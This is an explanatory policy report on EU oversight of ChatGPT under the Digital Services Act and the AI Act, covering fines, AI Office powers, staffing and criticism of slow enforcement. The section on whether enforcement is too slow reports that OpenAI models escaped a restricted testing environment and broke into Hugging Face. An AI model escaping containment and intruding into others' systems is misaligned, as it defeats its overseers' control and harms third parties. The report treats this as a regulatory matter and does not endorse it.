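It is still unclear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. Most people use it to chat, often without web search. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that the Commission doesn't appear to have separated chat from search. They argue that OpenAI may have to assess the chat function anyway, because the DSA also covers a service's "related systems". OpenAI could dispute this, and the outcome will determine whether the risk assessment covers, for example, a teenager's long conversations with the chatbot or mainly the sources it cites.

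Datta's headline was accurate and suitably cautious. The Commission was checking whether ChatGPT fell under the stricter rules, and ten months later it decided that ChatGPT did.

### One product under two laws

ChatGPT falls under both laws because the DSA regulates the service people use, while the AI Act's GPAI rules regulate the models behind it. If ChatGPT gave millions of voters the wrong election date, the Commission could ask under the DSA whether OpenAI had assessed that risk and done enough to reduce it. If the underlying model could help someone build a biological weapon, the AI Office would be responsible for dealing with that under the AI Act, even if the model had never been used in a chatbot.

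| | DSA | AI Act's GPAI rules |
|---|---|---|
| What they cover | ChatGPT as a search service | The models behind ChatGPT |
| Who supervises | The Commission, with Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán | The Commission's AI Office |
| When | Extra duties apply by January 2027 | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
| Maximum fine | 6% of worldwide turnover | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

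The AI Act's transparency rules for chatbots, which have applied since August 2026, cover ChatGPT as well.

Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, summarises an analysis by Lena-Maria Böswald, a researcher at the think tank interface. She sees the DSA as the main law for risks from ChatGPT's design and use, but thinks the AI Act is still necessary because the DSA doesn't regulate how companies build or train models. OpenAI can use its AI Act paperwork in its DSA risk assessment, but one can't replace the other. Böswald is more worried about the Commission's organisation, and recommends that its DSA team and the AI Office connect their risk assessments.

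Other companies that build products on OpenAI's models do not inherit ChatGPT's status, according to PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Facing Dual Regulatory Regimes Under New EU Designation*. PYMNTS still expects some indirect effects, such as revised contracts.

### Macron's complaint about slow cases

In November 2025 Datta and Théophane Hartmann reported Macron's complaint that the EU was slow to act against US technology companies. He was talking about the DSA, not the AI Act. "We have cases that have been at the Commission for two years," he said, according to razomua.media's *Macron said that Brussels "is afraid" to take on U.S. tech giants*, which relays a Politico report. He blamed American pressure and accused the Commission and the member states of being afraid to pursue the cases.

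Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, replied that Brussels was enforcing its digital laws. As TechSpot reported, he said that some investigations took longer because they covered several kinds of risk at once, and that the Commission wanted cases that would survive in court.

The Commission fined X, Musk's social network, €120 million the following month. In 2026 it fined two shopping sites over illegal goods. Temu was fined €200 million in May and AliExpress €550 million in July. Hajdari puts the total under the DSA at around €870 million. X, the only American company of the three, received only about a seventh of that, and Temu and AliExpress have Chinese owners.

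This fits Macron's suspicion, but three fines are too few to show that the Commission was afraid. It is also easier to prove that a shop sells counterfeit goods than that a social network harms public debate, which supports Regnier's explanation. And the Commission had fined Apple and Meta under the DMA, fines the Trump administration called "economic extortion". Macron's complaint about the pace was stronger, because a two-year investigation is slow when the product changes every few months. This will be an even bigger problem with AI models.

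### What the AI Office can do

In July 2025 the Commission published non-binding guidelines on how it interprets the law, to help companies work out whether the GPAI duties apply to them. As a rule of thumb, a model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The threshold at which the Act presumes systemic risk is 100 times as high. A company that modifies someone else's model normally becomes a provider itself only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. So a small firm that adapts an existing model to answer customers' questions will rarely count as a provider.

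For the first year of the duties for general-purpose AI, the AI Office had to rely largely on providers' cooperation. The European Commission describes "technical compliance dialogues" in which the office received information from providers and discussed how they assessed and reduced systemic risks.

The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a law firm's guide, explains that the Commission, acting through the AI Office, can now demand information and documents, access a model to evaluate it, and order the provider to correct a problem or reduce a risk. It can also order a provider to take a model off the market. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The 3% limit is the higher one for any company with a turnover above €500 million, and for a company the size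 of Google it is far more than €15 million.

The Digital Omnibus on AI added some finished products to the AI Office's responsibilities. Under the European Commission's original proposal, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), the office would have sole charge of an AI system if the same company made both the system and the GPAI model inside it. It would also supervise AI systems that form part of a very large platform or search engine. ChatGPT meets both descriptions. The change was meant to stop several national authorities from supervising the same product in different ways, but it also gave a small office more work. The Commission has drafted procedural rules for these cases, and the Future of Life Institute comments on them in its *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings*.

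### How many people does it have?

The best official staffing figure comes from Virkkunen, who gave it in reply to a Polish member of the Parliament shortly before enforcement began. The AI Office had "more than 140 staff members, including over 40 in its AI safety unit", according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Most people in the unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity.

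Two lower figures have also been published. The European Commission's *European AI Office* page gives "more than 125 staff", but Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* had already reported that number in 2025, so the page is probably out of date. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counts 36 people in the unit that evaluates models, which is close to Virkkunen's figure for the safety unit. A reader of the headline might mistake this for the size of the whole office.

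The office also took a long time to fill its senior posts. Kroet (2025) reported in *EU Commission still lacking lead scientific advisor on AI* that in May 2025 the office still had no lead scientific adviser, despite "dozens of applications". That December, Bertuzzi (2025) broke the news in *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office* that the safety unit had its first head, a year and a half after the office was set up. The adviser's post was still empty then. Alessandro Abate, a professor at Oxford, has since taken it, according to the University of Oxford's *Alessandro Abate appointed Lead Scientific Advisor at The AI Office*. The person meant to lead the scientific assessment of GPAI models arrived only around the time enforcement began.

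### Is enforcement too slow?

An early test of the new powers came in July 2026, when OpenAI models escaped a restricted testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Benifei complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post, and called on the AI Office to use its powers more actively. Gao (高, 2026) reports his criticism in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

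Others also raised concerns about enforcement that autumn. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament from Commission President Ursula von der Leyen's party, said that enforcement was "not on the level" he wanted and that the Commission's working methods were too slow for AI. Uuk's newsletter covers his remarks and a New York Times investigation that found tight budgets and staff shortages had hampered enforcement. Eight think tanks asked the Commission in an open letter to expand the enforcement team to 160 people by 2030, according to AI Founders' Czech article *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026).

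The critics are right that about 40 people is very few to check the work of companies that employ thousands. But more staff would not necessarily have helped with the Hugging Face break-in. The Act generally exempts testing done before a model's release, so it is unclear whether the AI Office could have punished OpenAI for the break-in. If the exemption applies, legislators would have to change the law to let the office punish such incidents.

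Virkkunen answered that the EU would keep enforcing its rules and called for closer cooperation between national AI safety organisations. She also promised to keep seeking an international agreement despite American resistance. Her reply did not directly address the complaint about staff.

The AI Office has begun to use its powers, though. It sent its first formal requests for information to GPAI providers on 24 August, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce the rules. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents GPAI providers in the EU, adds in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk got extra questions. The office has also opened channels for complaints, for whistleblowers and for companies that build on other providers' models, so it no longer has to rely on what providers choose to tell it.

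The requests for information were not accusations, and four days after they went out, Axios' *Europe's AI Act gets real* (2026) reported that the office had not yet pursued any company for misconduct. By early December 2026 there was no publicly known fine against a GPAI provider under the AI Act, nor any formal finding that one had broken the rules.
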